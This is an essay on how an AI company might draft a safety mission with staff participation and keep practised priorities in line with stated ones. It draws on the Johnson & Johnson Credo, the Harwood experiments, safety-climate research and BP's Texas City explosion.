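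According to Johnson & Johnson, Burke organised meetings in 1975, the year before he became chief executive, for managers to discuss whether the Credo was still relevant. *James E. Burke, 1925* (2012), an obituary on the company's history site, quotes his description of how this challenge to the Credo began. He brought in about 25 managers and told them that if they did not believe in the Credo and did not urge their employees to follow it, they should take it off their office walls. They then went through it section by section to recommend getting rid of it, changing it or committing to it as it stood. After two days of debate, an overwhelming majority voted to keep the philosophy but change some of the words.

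Burke believed the managers now regarded the Credo as their own philosophy and "not one foisted on them by a previous generation". The debate seems to have been real. Michael Santoro, a business professor, wrote in *It's time for J&J to challenge the Credo again* (MM&M, 2013) that executives openly questioned whether they could run a profitable business while following the Credo. A company that asks for comments on a draft rarely hears such doubts, partly because it rarely asks whether the text should exist.

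The meetings also had limits. Only managers took part, so employees who worked on a production line or visited hospitals had no direct say. According to the obituary, attendees left more committed to the Credo, as Burke had hoped. A manager who wanted to abandon it would have needed some courage to say so in front of the next chief executive. Most of what is known about the debate comes from Burke and the company, and both had reason to remember it as a success.

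Santoro credits the challenge with preparing the company for the Tylenol crisis of 1982, when someone poisoned capsules of its painkiller and killed several people. Johnson & Johnson recalled the product nationwide, although the heads of the Food and Drug Administration and the FBI favoured less drastic action. This is the best-known argument for the method, but one crisis can't show that the meetings caused the decision. Burke was in charge both times and might have ordered the recall even if he had never held the meetings.

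The company's later history suggests that any effect of the meetings wears off. Between September 2009 and July 2010, its McNeil division carried out seven recalls covering more than 136 million bottles of medicine. Two years before the recalls began, the company had cut its corporate quality staff by 35%. Burke had retired in 1989, and people who joined after the meetings had inherited the Credo, just as the managers of 1975 had. Santoro proposed another challenge. A company spokesman replied that the new chief executive, Alex Gorsky, and other leaders had already held similar sessions. But the recalls continued that autumn, so repeating the meetings was evidently not enough to prevent quality problems.

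### Advice from the nuclear industry

The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) recommends that an organisation develop four kinds of statement. A vision describes what the organisation wants to be in several years, such as the best safety performer in its industry. A mission sets out what it must do to get there, and may include targets such as reaching the top 25% of performers. Goals are more specific, such as cutting employees' average radiation exposure by 10% within a year. Values are standards that the organisation treats as inviolable, such as "safety is never compromised".

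A safety mission is closer to what the IAEA calls vision and values than to what it calls a mission, but the IAEA's advice on drafting is still useful. It holds that the real power of such statements comes from the process of developing them rather than from the words, and that they have no benefit unless the workforce genuinely shares them. It calls employee involvement essential but makes top management responsible for creating the vision and setting the values. It advises managers to explain what drives the vision and seek input from the workforce, which places its method at the commenting end of the ranking.

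The IAEA stops there because, it warns, giving employees more influence does not mean that managers give up their accountability or allow "uncontrolled and undirected employee participation". If a reactor is unsafe, the operator's managers have to answer for it, and they can't excuse themselves to a regulator by saying that the staff voted for the policy. This is a good reason to leave the final decision with someone accountable, but a weaker reason to have that person write the first draft, because a board can take responsibility for a text that other people wrote.

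The modest guidance for organisations at the earliest stage is that senior managers agree on a safety vision and communicate their safety policy, while other managers ask employees what training they need and hold joint safety meetings that are not adversarial. Staff who have never been invited to criticise a safety policy may not trust the first invitation. The IAEA also warns that where people readily accept large differences in status, they may follow instructions blindly even when a hazard changes unexpectedly. In a company like that, a request for comments might bring in very few, and leaders could easily mistake the silence for agreement.

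For this reason, some organisations use facilitators, whose job includes building trust and letting people express their frustration about a change without feeling judged. The IAEA based its suggestions on practitioners' experience of what had proved valuable in several countries, not on controlled comparisons, so the suggestions do not show how much difference each form of participation makes.

### Who wrote the AI companies' texts

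According to its introduction, OpenAI's 2018 charter reflects a strategy that OpenAI had refined over two years, "including feedback from many people internal and external". That describes commenting, the weakest of the four forms. The charter does not name its drafters, state how many people gave feedback, explain what changed as a result or mention a vote.

These details would be especially useful for the charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the specifics left to agreements in each case. If staff argued over the choice of two years, or over offering a typical condition rather than a binding one, a record of the argument would help later employees see whether the flexibility was a compromise or an afterthought, and how seriously to take the promise.

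Google staff gave their input by protesting. In spring 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They asked him to cancel Google's part in the project and to adopt a clear policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. That June, Pichai published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons. He added that Google would continue working with governments and the military in other areas.

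The staff therefore had a large influence on what the principles covered and when they appeared, but did not get the rule they had asked for. A protest differs from the four forms above because the company does not choose the subject or the participants. It can also be more powerful than a consultation, since a company finds it hard to ignore thousands of employees whose skills it needs. But a protest is a poor way to settle wording, because a petition short enough for thousands of people to sign can't easily say which kinds of military work would be acceptable. Leaders write the details afterwards, and they may set limits that many of the signatories would not have chosen.

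Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The idea came from METR, an outside organisation then called ARC Evals, which introduced the concept of such policies that year and which Anthropic credited with inspiring its approach. Anthropic's board approved the policy. These facts don't show how much influence Anthropic's ordinary researchers had on the policy's thresholds and safeguards.

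Outside pressure also helped produce the frameworks that followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish one, and METR counts four more that have since joined. A company that has to publish a document because of a summit pledge, or a law such as California's Senate Bill 53, is likely to start by asking its lawyers and policy staff what the document must contain. It may well consult its researchers too, but its first concern is to satisfy people outside the company.

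Some frameworks give particular specialists a defined role. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the descriptions of how each risk could lead to severe harm. Magic, which builds AI for programmers, commits to developing its tests for dangerous capabilities with input from relevant experts. David Robinson was the lead drafter of OpenAI's framework, so its authorship is not completely anonymous.

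It makes sense for experts to write much of a framework. Few employees can judge how much help a novice would need to make a biological weapon, and a vote would not make the answer more accurate. But an engineer, a recruiter and a security guard may all have useful views on what the company should give up to prevent such an attack, and each may have to live with the result. A company can therefore leave the thresholds in its framework to experts and still ask everyone for input on its mission.

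### A procedure for a company of 1,000

None of the organisations described above used all four forms of participation. An AI company with 1,000 employees could combine them in about four months. The numbers below are illustrative.

The board begins by publishing a short list of what is not open to change, with a reason for each item. The list might include the company's legal form and its duty to obey the law. Everything else is open, including what the company will give up for safety and who can make exceptions. If the board has already decided that it will never delay a release by more than a month, the list should say so. Staff who spend weeks debating a question and then learn that it was closed from the start will probably trust the next consultation less.

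A group of 15 then writes the draft. The chief executive picks three senior leaders, and managers elect three from among themselves. The other nine are employees who don't manage anyone, drawn by lot from volunteers in different departments so that leaders can't choose only people who agree with them. At least two of the nine should have joined in the past year, and at least one should work on products or sales, where the downsides of a delay are easiest to see. A facilitator who does not report to anyone in the group runs the meetings.

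Before writing anything, the group asks every team for real cases in which safety conflicted with time or money. A team might describe a test it cut short, a customer it turned away or a release it nearly postponed. The group picks about ten of these cases and writes a draft of no more than two pages. It then checks what the draft would have required in each case. If two members reach opposite conclusions from the same clause, the clause needs more work.

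Everyone in the company then has two weeks to comment, by name or anonymously. At the same rate of participation as ValuesJam, only about 160 people would comment, so the company also holds challenge sessions during working hours. Forty sessions of 25 people would cover the whole staff. In each half-day session, participants recommend keeping, changing or dropping each clause of the draft. Managers attend different sessions from the people who report to them. The sessions take about 500 working days, which is more than two years of one person's time. A company that can't spare that much time could invite 200 employees chosen by lot, which would take 100 days, but the other 800 could then comment only in writing.

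The drafting group sorts the comments and the results of the sessions into distinct objections and answers every one in a log that all staff can read. Software can help to group similar comments, but two members of the group should read each one. Anyone who thinks that the log misstates their objection can have it corrected. Some entries might look like this:

| Objection | Decision | Answer |
|---|---|---|
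| The draft puts safety first but never says what we would give up. | Accepted | We will now miss a release date if a required safety test is unfinished. |
| If we wait, a less careful competitor may release first. | Accepted in part | The board may make an exception, but must give staff its reasons in writing within five days. |
| The mission should list the tests we run. | Rejected | The tests change too often. They belong in the safety framework. |
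| We should refuse all military work. | Undecided | The group could not agree, so staff will vote on this clause separately. |

The log makes it harder for the group to drop an awkward objection quietly, because the person who raised it can look for the answer. It also gives future employees the reasons behind each clause, which OpenAI's charter doesn't include. The company would have to leave out of the log any details that could identify anonymous critics or reveal a security weakness.

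Staff then vote by secret ballot on the whole text and on any clause that the group could not settle. The text passes if two-thirds of those voting approve it and the votes in favour come from at least half of all staff. The second condition prevents a small number of voters from passing the text on behalf of everyone. If 600 of the company's 1,000 staff voted and 400 were in favour, the text would fail despite its two-thirds majority, because only 40% of all staff had approved it. The company publishes the turnout with the result so that nobody can later claim that all staff agreed.

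The board makes the final decision, because its members are legally responsible for the company. It can approve the text or send it back once with written reasons, but can't rewrite it after the vote. If the board sends the text back, the drafting group responds to the reasons, revises the text if necessary and holds a second ballot. If the board and the staff still disagree, the board may adopt a mission of its own, but the published version must state that the staff did not ratify it.

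## Whether taking part in the drafting makes people committed

Giving every employee half a day to argue over two pages of text is expensive. The usual justification is that people support what they helped to create. This combines three claims: people who help shape a text understand it better, they come to regard it as theirs, and they still do when following it requires sacrifices. One can be true without the others. An engineer might understand the mission perfectly but feel no attachment to it, or feel attached only until it first delays a release. Researchers have mostly studied whether people commit to decisions they helped to make, and the best-known experiment took place in a pyjama factory.

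### The pyjama factory

The Harwood Manufacturing Corporation employed about 600 people at its factory in Marion, Virginia. Its head, Alfred Marrow, had studied with the social psychologist Kurt Lewin and let Lewin's students run experiments on the factory floor. Most workers earned piece rates, and when managers changed a job, output usually fell and people quit. In 1947 Lester Coch, the personnel manager, and John French, one of Lewin's former students, compared several ways of introducing these changes.

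In a study published in 1948, Coch and French compared four groups of workers whose jobs were being changed. Managers told 18 pressers that competition required a new method and a new piece rate, and let them ask questions. A group of 13 folders chose representatives to help design the new job and set the rate. In two smaller groups, of eight and seven workers, everyone took part. The pressers hardly recovered their old speed, clashed with their supervisor and filed grievances, and three of them left within 40 days. The folders recovered in about two weeks. The two groups in which everyone took part recovered within days and went on to work about 14% faster than before. Nobody left the other three groups in those 40 days.

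Two and a half months later, Coch and French brought 13 of the pressers back together for another change. This time everyone took part, and they recovered quickly too. This is the most persuasive result, because the same people had reacted so differently before. But the unhappiest pressers had probably left by then, and Desmond and Wilson (2018) point out in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* that the original paper does not account for two of the 18.

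The experiment is weaker evidence about participation than its reputation suggests. Writers on management still treat it as a landmark, and Warrick (2025) calls it the first major study of resistance to change. But the groups were tiny, and the pressers were an unusual choice for comparison, since Lewin had already singled them out for holding down their output and turning on a colleague who worked too fast. The participating groups also heard a better explanation. Coch and French showed them two garments and told them that one had sold in 1946 for twice the price of the other in 1947. The pressers were told only that competition made the change necessary. The participating groups may have recovered faster because they had a say, or because they had a vivid reason to accept the change.

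### Why the result did not repeat in Norway

French tried again in a Norwegian shoe factory with Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås. They gave some work groups a say in how the factory introduced new products and left others with the usual arrangements. They reported in 1960 that the groups with a say produced no more than the others but had somewhat better attitudes to management and the job, mainly among workers who thought they had as much influence as they should.

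The researchers offered two explanations. First, the groups' decisions, such as who would make which product, had little to do with how fast anyone worked. Second, the workers may not have seen this kind of participation as legitimate. Norwegian workers were used to influencing their employers through trade unions, so a meeting where a manager invited them to decide things directly could seem irregular, or a poor substitute for bargaining.

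The researchers proposed the legitimacy explanation after seeing the results, so the experiment suggests it but does not test it. Harwood's workers in Virginia also had a union, which had won the right to negotiate their piece rates only months before Coch and French changed them. If participation fails when it bypasses a union, it should have failed there too. It may matter that the Norwegian unions had been established for decades, while Harwood's was new.

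Still, the idea is useful to an AI company, because its staff arrive with different expectations of how much say they should have. A researcher used to debating every decision in a university department may find a two-week comment period insulting, while someone from a company where executives decided everything may be surprised to be asked. The same consultation could strengthen one person's commitment and weaken the other's, so it would help the drafters to find out beforehand what staff regard as a fair say.

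### An experiment designed by opponents

By the 1980s, the researchers Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite conclusions about goals at work. Latham's experiments suggested that people tried about as hard to meet a goal someone had assigned them as one they had helped to set. Erez found that people were more committed and performed better when they had discussed and accepted the goal. Both had good evidence, and they designed experiments together to resolve the disagreement, with Edwin Locke as mediator. They began by systematically reviewing each other's studies, according to SIOP, the professional body for industrial and organisational psychologists.

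The researchers looked for differences in procedure that might explain the disagreement and tested them in four experiments, published in 1988. The most important difference was how the experimenter assigned the goal. Latham's experimenters had given people a reason for it and treated it as something they could achieve, while Erez's had simply told them what to do. In a direct comparison with equally difficult goals, people who were given a reason did about as well as those who had helped to set the goal, as Latham had found. People who received a curt order were less committed and performed worse than those who had taken part, as Erez had found.

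A small group of founders could therefore write a mission on their own and still get much of the commitment that joint drafting would produce, if they explained it well. OpenAI's charter, for example, explains that it promises to help a rival because a race in the final stages of developing AGI could leave no time for adequate safety precautions. An engineer can weigh that reason against her own values, as internalisation requires.

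How leaders give the reason also matters. In 1994 Edward Deci and colleagues gave students the dull task of watching a screen and pressing a key when a light appeared. They varied whether the experimenter explained the task's purpose, admitted that it was boring, and avoided pressuring language. Students who had received at least two of these spent more time on the task later, when they believed they were free to stop. A chief executive explaining why the company may postpone a release could likewise admit that the delay will be frustrating and may reduce bonuses.

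Explaining a goal would be harder in an AI company than it was in the laboratory studies. The participants were mostly students doing short tasks with little at stake, so the reason for a goal only had to sound sensible. An AI company's staff know the subject and can dispute the reason, so a prepared speech will not be enough. To explain a mission well, leaders have to hear and answer staff's objections. If they change the text when they have no good answer, staff are already taking part in the drafting.

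### Whether drafters understand the text better

The experiments on participation rarely measured whether writing a rule teaches people what it means, though it seems obvious that it does. Latham, Locke and Dawna Winters came close in a 1994 experiment that separated helping to set a goal from helping to work out how to reach it. Setting the goal together made no difference to performance, but people who discussed how to do the task did better, largely because they found better methods and gained confidence.

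By analogy, staff would learn more from working through difficult cases than from choosing between "ensure" and "promote" in the opening sentence. A company could easily test whether drafting improves understanding by giving the same unfamiliar cases to people who attended the drafting sessions, people who only heard the reasons, and people who only read the text, then comparing how well each group recognised what the mission required. If those who heard the reasons did as well as the drafters, better understanding would be a poor argument for involving everybody in the drafting.

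### What reviews of many studies found

Researchers have disagreed about what reviews of the research on participation show. In 1994 John Wagner reanalysed one review that was widely cited as showing strong benefits, then compared it with ten others. He concluded that all eleven supported the finding that participation affects performance and satisfaction, but that the average effect is so small it may not matter much in practice.

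Weber, Unterrainer and Höge (2019), in *Psychological Research on Organisational Democracy*, object that most such reviews drew on conventional companies, where managers still made the important decisions. They combined 60 studies that each included at least one democratic enterprise, such as a worker cooperative, where employees have a lasting and binding say in major decisions. "Value-based commitment" had a correlation of 0.40 with working in an organisation with democratic structures, 0.34 with owning part of the organisation, and 0.46 with feeling that one personally had a say, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Feeling that one had a say was less strongly correlated with job satisfaction, at 0.25.

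These figures are the best evidence in the literature that participation and commitment go together, but they do not show that one causes the other. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, and somebody who already believes in cooperatives is more likely to join one. Workers who like their employer may also remember having more influence than they had. The measure of commitment also combined emotional attachment with a sense of obligation, and neither is the same as endorsement.

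The figures are also hard to apply to a drafting exercise, because Weber and colleagues define organisational democracy as ongoing, institutional participation and exclude anything occasional. A company that invites staff to write a mission but makes every later decision without them would not qualify. The results are more relevant to whether staff should have a permanent role in applying and changing the mission. They are still somewhat encouraging for a company that can't involve everyone, because working under democratic structures was almost as closely related to commitment as feeling that one had a personal say. Weber and colleagues suggest that people who seldom take part may still benefit because they can bring their problems to colleagues who have real influence.

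Quality circles are a more modest form of participation, in which small groups of workers meet regularly to solve problems in their own area. *Effects of Participation in Decision Making on Performance and Employee Attitudes* (2007), a meta-analysis of 36 studies, found moderate effects on performance but small ones on attitudes. If drafting a mission together worked the same way, it would improve the text more than staff's feelings about it. That could still justify the time, since staff may know things the founders don't, such as that a team cut a test short.

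Randomised experiments in real workplaces are rare, but Wu and Paluck ran one with 65 work groups, 1,752 workers in all, at a Chinese textile factory. In half of the groups, workers spent 20 minutes each week talking about their work and goals while their supervisors had to listen. The other groups kept their usual meetings, in which the supervisor did the talking. After six weeks, workers in the participating groups were about 10% more productive than the others, and the difference lasted through nine more weeks of measurement. The participating workers were also more likely to stay at the factory.

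A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the workers had not chosen which kind of meeting they attended. A little participation also had a large effect in a factory where workers did not expect to be consulted. This is hard to reconcile with the legitimacy explanation for Norway, unless people object less to an unfamiliar way of influencing decisions when they have no established way to lose. But the workers were discussing their own jobs, which they could improve the next day. Staff discussing what an AI company should do about a danger that may be years away have much less to act on.

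### When the mission becomes expensive

Nine weeks is long for this research but short compared with how long a mission has to last. An earlier experiment at Harwood shows the risk of extrapolating from early success. From December 1942 to August 1943, Alexander Bavelas, another of Lewin's students, had groups of workers decide their own output targets. Lewin announced a substantial and permanent increase in production, but by February 1944 production at the factory had fallen steeply, according to Desmond and Wilson. When French repeated the experiment, he got very different results at first and blamed his own inexperience at leading groups democratically. If he was right, a company could copy the procedure exactly and still fail because the person running the meetings was inexperienced.

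The kind of sacrifice also differs. The Harwood workers accepted a change that their managers wanted, whereas an employee following a safety mission may have to ask for a delay that her manager does not want, on behalf of people she will never meet. Participation might make workers more willing to go along with managers but no more willing to resist them. None of the experiments described here tested this possibility.

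Output goals also give people frequent feedback. A worker folding pyjamas knew by the end of the day how many she had folded, and could see whether the new method worked. A researcher who delays a release to prevent a catastrophe will usually see nothing happen, whether or not the delay was necessary, and so lacks the regular successes that might sustain commitment.

Research on industrial safety is closer to the subject, though it is thin. When the FAA, the US aviation regulator, introduced a 2026 literature review, it observed that many attempts to change safety cultures fail for lack of evidence-based strategies. In one of the more useful comparisons, researchers evaluated safety projects in 17 companies for the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment. Three features distinguished the successful projects from the failures: dialogue with employees about working safely, support from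 top management, and a charismatic, creative and persistent coordinator.

*Safety Culture Change in Two Companies* (Hale, Jacobs and Oor, 2010) examined two of the projects more closely. A maker of reinforced concrete parts gave its workers and first-line supervisors a much bigger role in finding and reporting hazards and deciding how to remove them. It also held workshops on how people perceive risk. Behaviour and safety climate improved, and injuries fell significantly between the three years before the project began and the four years after. A fork-lift truck maker did many of the same things with less success, and most of its fall in injuries came before the main measures started.

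Injuries fell at the fork-lift company, but its programme did not cause the fall, though a less careful evaluation might have concluded that it did. The concrete company's results are more convincing, but its workers were dealing with hazards they could point to rather than writing a statement of principles, and the company acted on what they said. The successful projects all had committed executives and an energetic coordinator as well as dialogue, so nobody can tell how much dialogue would have achieved alone. An AI company that copied only the meetings might not get the same results.

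### Consultation when leaders have already decided

The union at Harwood remembered the experiment differently from the researchers. The International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union had signed its agreement with the company at the end of 1946. William Gomberg, who headed the union's engineering section, later said that nobody had told the union about the experiment, although it changed piece rates that the union was there to negotiate. Marrow thought the union probably did know, but confirmed that the company had not announced the experiment. Gomberg recalled telling Coch that the union had no interest in cooperation meant to achieve "his exclusive objective". Some workers later walked out, which Gomberg attributed to growing tension over the company's methods and Marrow to a quarrel within the union.

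Nobody can now settle who was right about the walkout, but Desmond and Wilson show that the workers had reason to want independent advice. Consumer prices rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947, so a union official would probably have questioned the story of the garment that had lost half its price. The workers could help to design the new job, but there is no sign that management would have accepted a lower production target from them. In *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research*, Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen (2017) call this involvement rather than participation, because workers influenced how the factory would become more efficient but not whether that should be the goal. They also ask whether the workers could have refused to take part.

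The consultation still worked in the short run, at least for output. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested something similar in the laboratory. An experimenter set students a work target. Some students could give their views before the decision, some only after the experimenter had announced it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change the target thought it fairer than those who could not speak.

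These students knew that the experimenter had already decided, so nobody had misled them. The harm comes when people think they are influencing a decision and then discover they never could. In 2012, Gerdien de Vries and colleagues found that employees of a Dutch health-care organisation who believed managers would disregard their views spoke up less, and that this was associated with more conflict in their teams. For a safety mission, silence is more serious than conflict, because an engineer who concludes from the drafting sessions that objections are pointless may also keep quiet about a strange test result.

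Outside pressure can produce consultation that exists mainly on paper. In Bangladesh, the law requires larger factories to have safety committees that include worker representatives. Boudreau (2023) worked with 29 international clothing companies that had agreed to enforce this requirement on their suppliers. The study tested the effect in 84 factories, with enforcement starting immediately in about half of them, chosen at random. An earlier version, Boudreau (2021), explains how a factory can comply without much effort, for example by keeping a list of committee members who never assess the factory's risks. Enforcement increased compliance and improved safety slightly, with the largest gains in well-managed factories. In badly managed ones, safety did not improve and workers became less satisfied with their jobs, perhaps because a committee that changes nothing reminds them how little influence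 they have.

In his 1950s Harvard Business Review article *How to Deal With Resistance to Change*, Paul Lawrence praised the Harwood experiment as the most systematic study of its kind in a factory, but warned that participation would not work for managers who used it to get people to do what the managers had already decided. If leaders of an AI company have already settled a clause, they can say so from the start. The experiments by Latham, Erez and Locke suggest that this need not reduce commitment much if the leaders give a good reason.

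## When stated priorities differ from practised ones

Once a company has a mission, staff see what happens on their teams when safety gets in the way of the work. Dov Zohar, who wrote the first safety climate questionnaire, argues that they learn the company's real priorities from these conflicts. Almost every company has a policy that ranks safety above profit, so staff learn little from the policy. They learn more from which goal a manager chooses when the two conflict.

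Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, explain how employees work out which behaviour their company will reward when its rules and requests are numerous and sometimes contradictory. A manager may have a special reason for any one decision, so employees look for a pattern. If supervisors repeatedly enforce safety procedures only when production pressure is low, workers conclude that speed matters more, whatever the official policy. They can draw this conclusion from any clear and stable pattern, even one that nobody announced or intended.

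### A failed test before a launch

Suppose an AI company's mission promises that it will miss a release date rather than release a model that has failed a required safety test. A new model is due out on Thursday. On Monday an engineer reports that it gave dangerous help in six of 200 test conversations, when the company's limit is two. Fixing the problem and repeating the test would take two weeks, and a competitor may release its own model in the meantime. The manager in charge could respond in several ways:

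| What the manager does | What the team may conclude |
|---|---|
| Postpones the release and tells customers why | The mission applies even when it costs money |
| Removes the feature that failed and releases the rest on time | Safety can change the product, but perhaps not the date |
| Releases on time and promises a fix within a month | Safety comes second, at least until the fix arrives |
| Raises the limit from two to six | The limits depend on the schedule |
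| Has the engineer repeat the test until the model passes | The company wants a pass more than it wants to know the answer |

The manager might have a good reason for any of these except the last. The limit of two may have been a poor guess, or the six answers may have been less dangerous than they looked. But a manager who is making excuses will also give a technical reason, so the team can't tell much from one launch, though they can from five. If the company reconsiders its limits only when they threaten a launch date, and always loosens them, staff will stop believing the reasons.

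Colleagues will also notice if the engineer who reported the failure later gets a poor review for missing her other goals, or if the manager who released on time gets promoted. Anna, the engineer who files reports for her bonus, would then probably file fewer. Carla, who endorses the mission, might keep reporting for longer. But *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources*, a 2020 study of risky behaviour at work, points out that employees may personally favour safety and still do whatever their organisation is most likely to reward. Many employees can therefore endorse a company's mission without acting on it.

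### Why the immediate manager matters

Zohar and Luria wanted to know whether workers get their idea of the priorities from top managers or from their own supervisor. They surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 factories, asking about top managers and supervisors separately. Over the next three months, observers visited each group at seven random times and recorded how often people worked safely. A safety inspector also audited each factory.

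Factories where workers thought top managers took safety seriously did better in the audits, with a correlation of 0.46. Groups that thought the same of their supervisor behaved more safely, with a correlation of 0.38. Workers' views of top managers also predicted how safely they behaved, but not after accounting for each group's view of its supervisor. Top managers seem to have influenced workers' behaviour only through the supervisors. Zohar and Luria think this is because a supervisor praises, criticises and hands out jobs every day, while pay rises and promotions are rare and uncertain.

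Top managers still limit supervisors' choices. Supervisors differed less from one another in factories where workers agreed about top management's priorities, and where the work was routine and followed detailed procedures, though these effects were small. Frontier AI research is far from routine, so the head of a research team probably has more freedom to interpret the mission than a supervisor in a food factory. Two teams in the same company could reasonably describe its priorities in opposite ways.

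Of the groups whose safety climate was very different from the rest of their factory's, 84.2% had a better one. Zohar and Luria infer that top managers more readily tolerate a supervisor who is stricter than them about safety than one who is laxer, though perhaps only while the strictness requires little sacrifice. This is a reason not to judge an AI company by its most careful teams. A factory worker can put on safety glasses without asking the chief executive, but the researchers who test a model usually don't decide when to release it, so a company could have excellent testing teams and still release too early.

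### Changing what managers talk about

If staff learn priorities from their managers, a company might change the climate by changing what managers say and do. Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, tried this by giving supervisors weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers. The feedback was based on short interviews in which workers described their latest conversation with the supervisor. The supervisors' own managers saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety was a high priority.

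The share of conversations about safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell and climate scores improved in the 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback, while neither changed in the 18 comparison groups. Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, repeated the exercise in three companies, this time also involving senior managers. In the refining section of an oil refinery, the share of conversations about safety rose from about 35% to 50% in three months. It continued to rise after the feedback stopped and levelled off at around 70%. This suggests that managers had changed what they expected of supervisors, although the refinery study had no separate control group.

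A later experiment provides stronger evidence. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, randomly split the 26 teams of a heavy manufacturing company in half. Supervisors in one half had two feedback sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart. Each supervisor saw a bar chart of how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to workers in recent conversations, and set a goal for the next session. The other supervisors got no feedback until the study was over.

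| Measure | Feedback: before | Feedback: after | No feedback: before | No feedback: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in conversations (1 to 3) | 1.84 | 2.78 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in conversations (1 to 3) | 2.27 | 1.41 | 2.38 | 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.93 | 3.19 | 3.29 |
| Safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01 | 7.79 | 6.23 | 6.09 |

The audit scores are the most convincing evidence, because the auditors did not know which half each team was in. The researchers wanted supervisors to discuss safety and production together, by raising the particular safety rule that a production problem made harder to follow, rather than adding a reminder to be careful at the end of a talk about deadlines. For an AI company, that would mean including time to repeat a failed test in the launch plan, instead of opening the launch meeting with a slide about the mission.

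Zohar and Polachek attribute the gap between policy and practice to decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a formal policy to satisfy outsiders while daily work goes on as before. Their experiment narrowed that gap at very little cost, but in favourable conditions. Senior management supported the project, and supervisors could address the hazards themselves. A team leader at an AI company would find it harder to talk convincingly about safety if the chief executive had already announced the release date.

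### How closely climate is related to accidents

Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined the results of many studies and found that a group's shared safety climate was more closely related to accidents and injuries than any other factor they examined, including personality and attitudes to the job. Groups with better climates had fewer accidents (a correlation of about -0.39). The correlation with an individual's own view of the climate was only about -0.14. One reason may be that a single worker's accidents depend heavily on luck, which partly evens out across a group.

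A correlation of -0.39 is large for this kind of research, but it leaves around 85% of the variation in accidents unexplained. Accident records are also unreliable. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, cite a government audit suggesting that American workers may leave up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. A workplace with a bad safety climate may therefore look safer in its records than it is.

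There is less evidence on whether companies can prevent accidents by deliberately changing their culture. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review from 2022, included no studies of safety culture as a way to reduce accidents. It included 11 on improving climate and safety norms, only two of which were randomised trials. None of this research concerns the severe accidents that AI companies say they want to prevent. It supports the claim that staff respond to practised priorities, but doesn't show how much a better climate would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

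### Values on a company's website

In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), the economists Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales examined the websites of the large American companies in the S&P 500. About 85% had a section on corporate culture. The most common value was innovation, which 80% of them mentioned, followed by integrity and respect at 70%. The researchers found no relationship between the values a company advertised and its performance.

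They then used employee surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. Staff had said whether their managers' actions matched their words and whether managers were honest and ethical in business. Companies whose managers were rated more highly tended to be more productive, more profitable and more attractive to job applicants. A company's own claims of integrity were not related to its performance.

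The companies in these surveys had chosen to take part, and people may think better of their managers when business is going well. The finding about advertised values is also narrower than it first appears. When most companies claim integrity, readers can't use the claim to tell good companies from bad ones. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival is much more specific, and few other companies have made anything like it. Guiso and colleagues did not test promises of that kind.

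They also found that publicly traded companies were less able to maintain integrity than private ones. This is an average across ordinary businesses, but it is relevant to Anthropic, which is about to have public shareholders who may judge it every quarter.

### BP after Texas City

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up an independent panel, led by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety culture at its five American refineries. BP had already stated ambitious priorities of no accidents, no harm to people and no damage to the environment.

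The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that BP had not made process safety a core value at the five refineries it reviewed. Process safety means preventing major fires, explosions and toxic leaks. BP's managers had concentrated on personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions. They mistook improving injury rates for a sign that the refineries were under control, but those rates don't show whether equipment such as critical alarms is working.

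The panel said BP gave refinery managers a lot of freedom without telling them clearly what it expected on process safety, and overloaded the refineries with initiatives. It did not conclude that BP had deliberately withheld money from safety to save costs. The five refineries also differed. The panel found an open and trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point in Washington state, but not at Texas City. Both sites had the same company statement, so the difference must have come from something else, most likely local managers and each site's history.

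An AI company could repeat BP's mistake. It can easily count how often a model insults a user or invents a fact, and these numbers may improve with every release. But they are weak evidence of whether the model would help someone build a weapon or evade its developers' control. Staff who see managers celebrate these numbers will work on improving them.

### The dispute over zero accidents

BP's goal is an example of a "zero accident vision", which many industrial companies have adopted. Gerard Zwetsloot and colleagues defend it in *The case for research into the zero accident vision* (2013). They see zero as a guiding ambition rather than a target the company must hit each year. They argue that any other number is hard to justify to staff, since a company that plans for five serious accidents has accepted that five people will be hurt. The vision can also encourage managers to look for new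 ways to prevent accidents instead of settling for last year's result.

In a later study, Zwetsloot and colleagues surveyed more than 8,000 people at 27 European companies that had adopted the vision and found strong commitment to it among both managers and workers. This suggests that staff can take such an ambitious statement seriously, but because the study included no companies without the vision, it does not show that the statement caused their commitment or prevented accidents.

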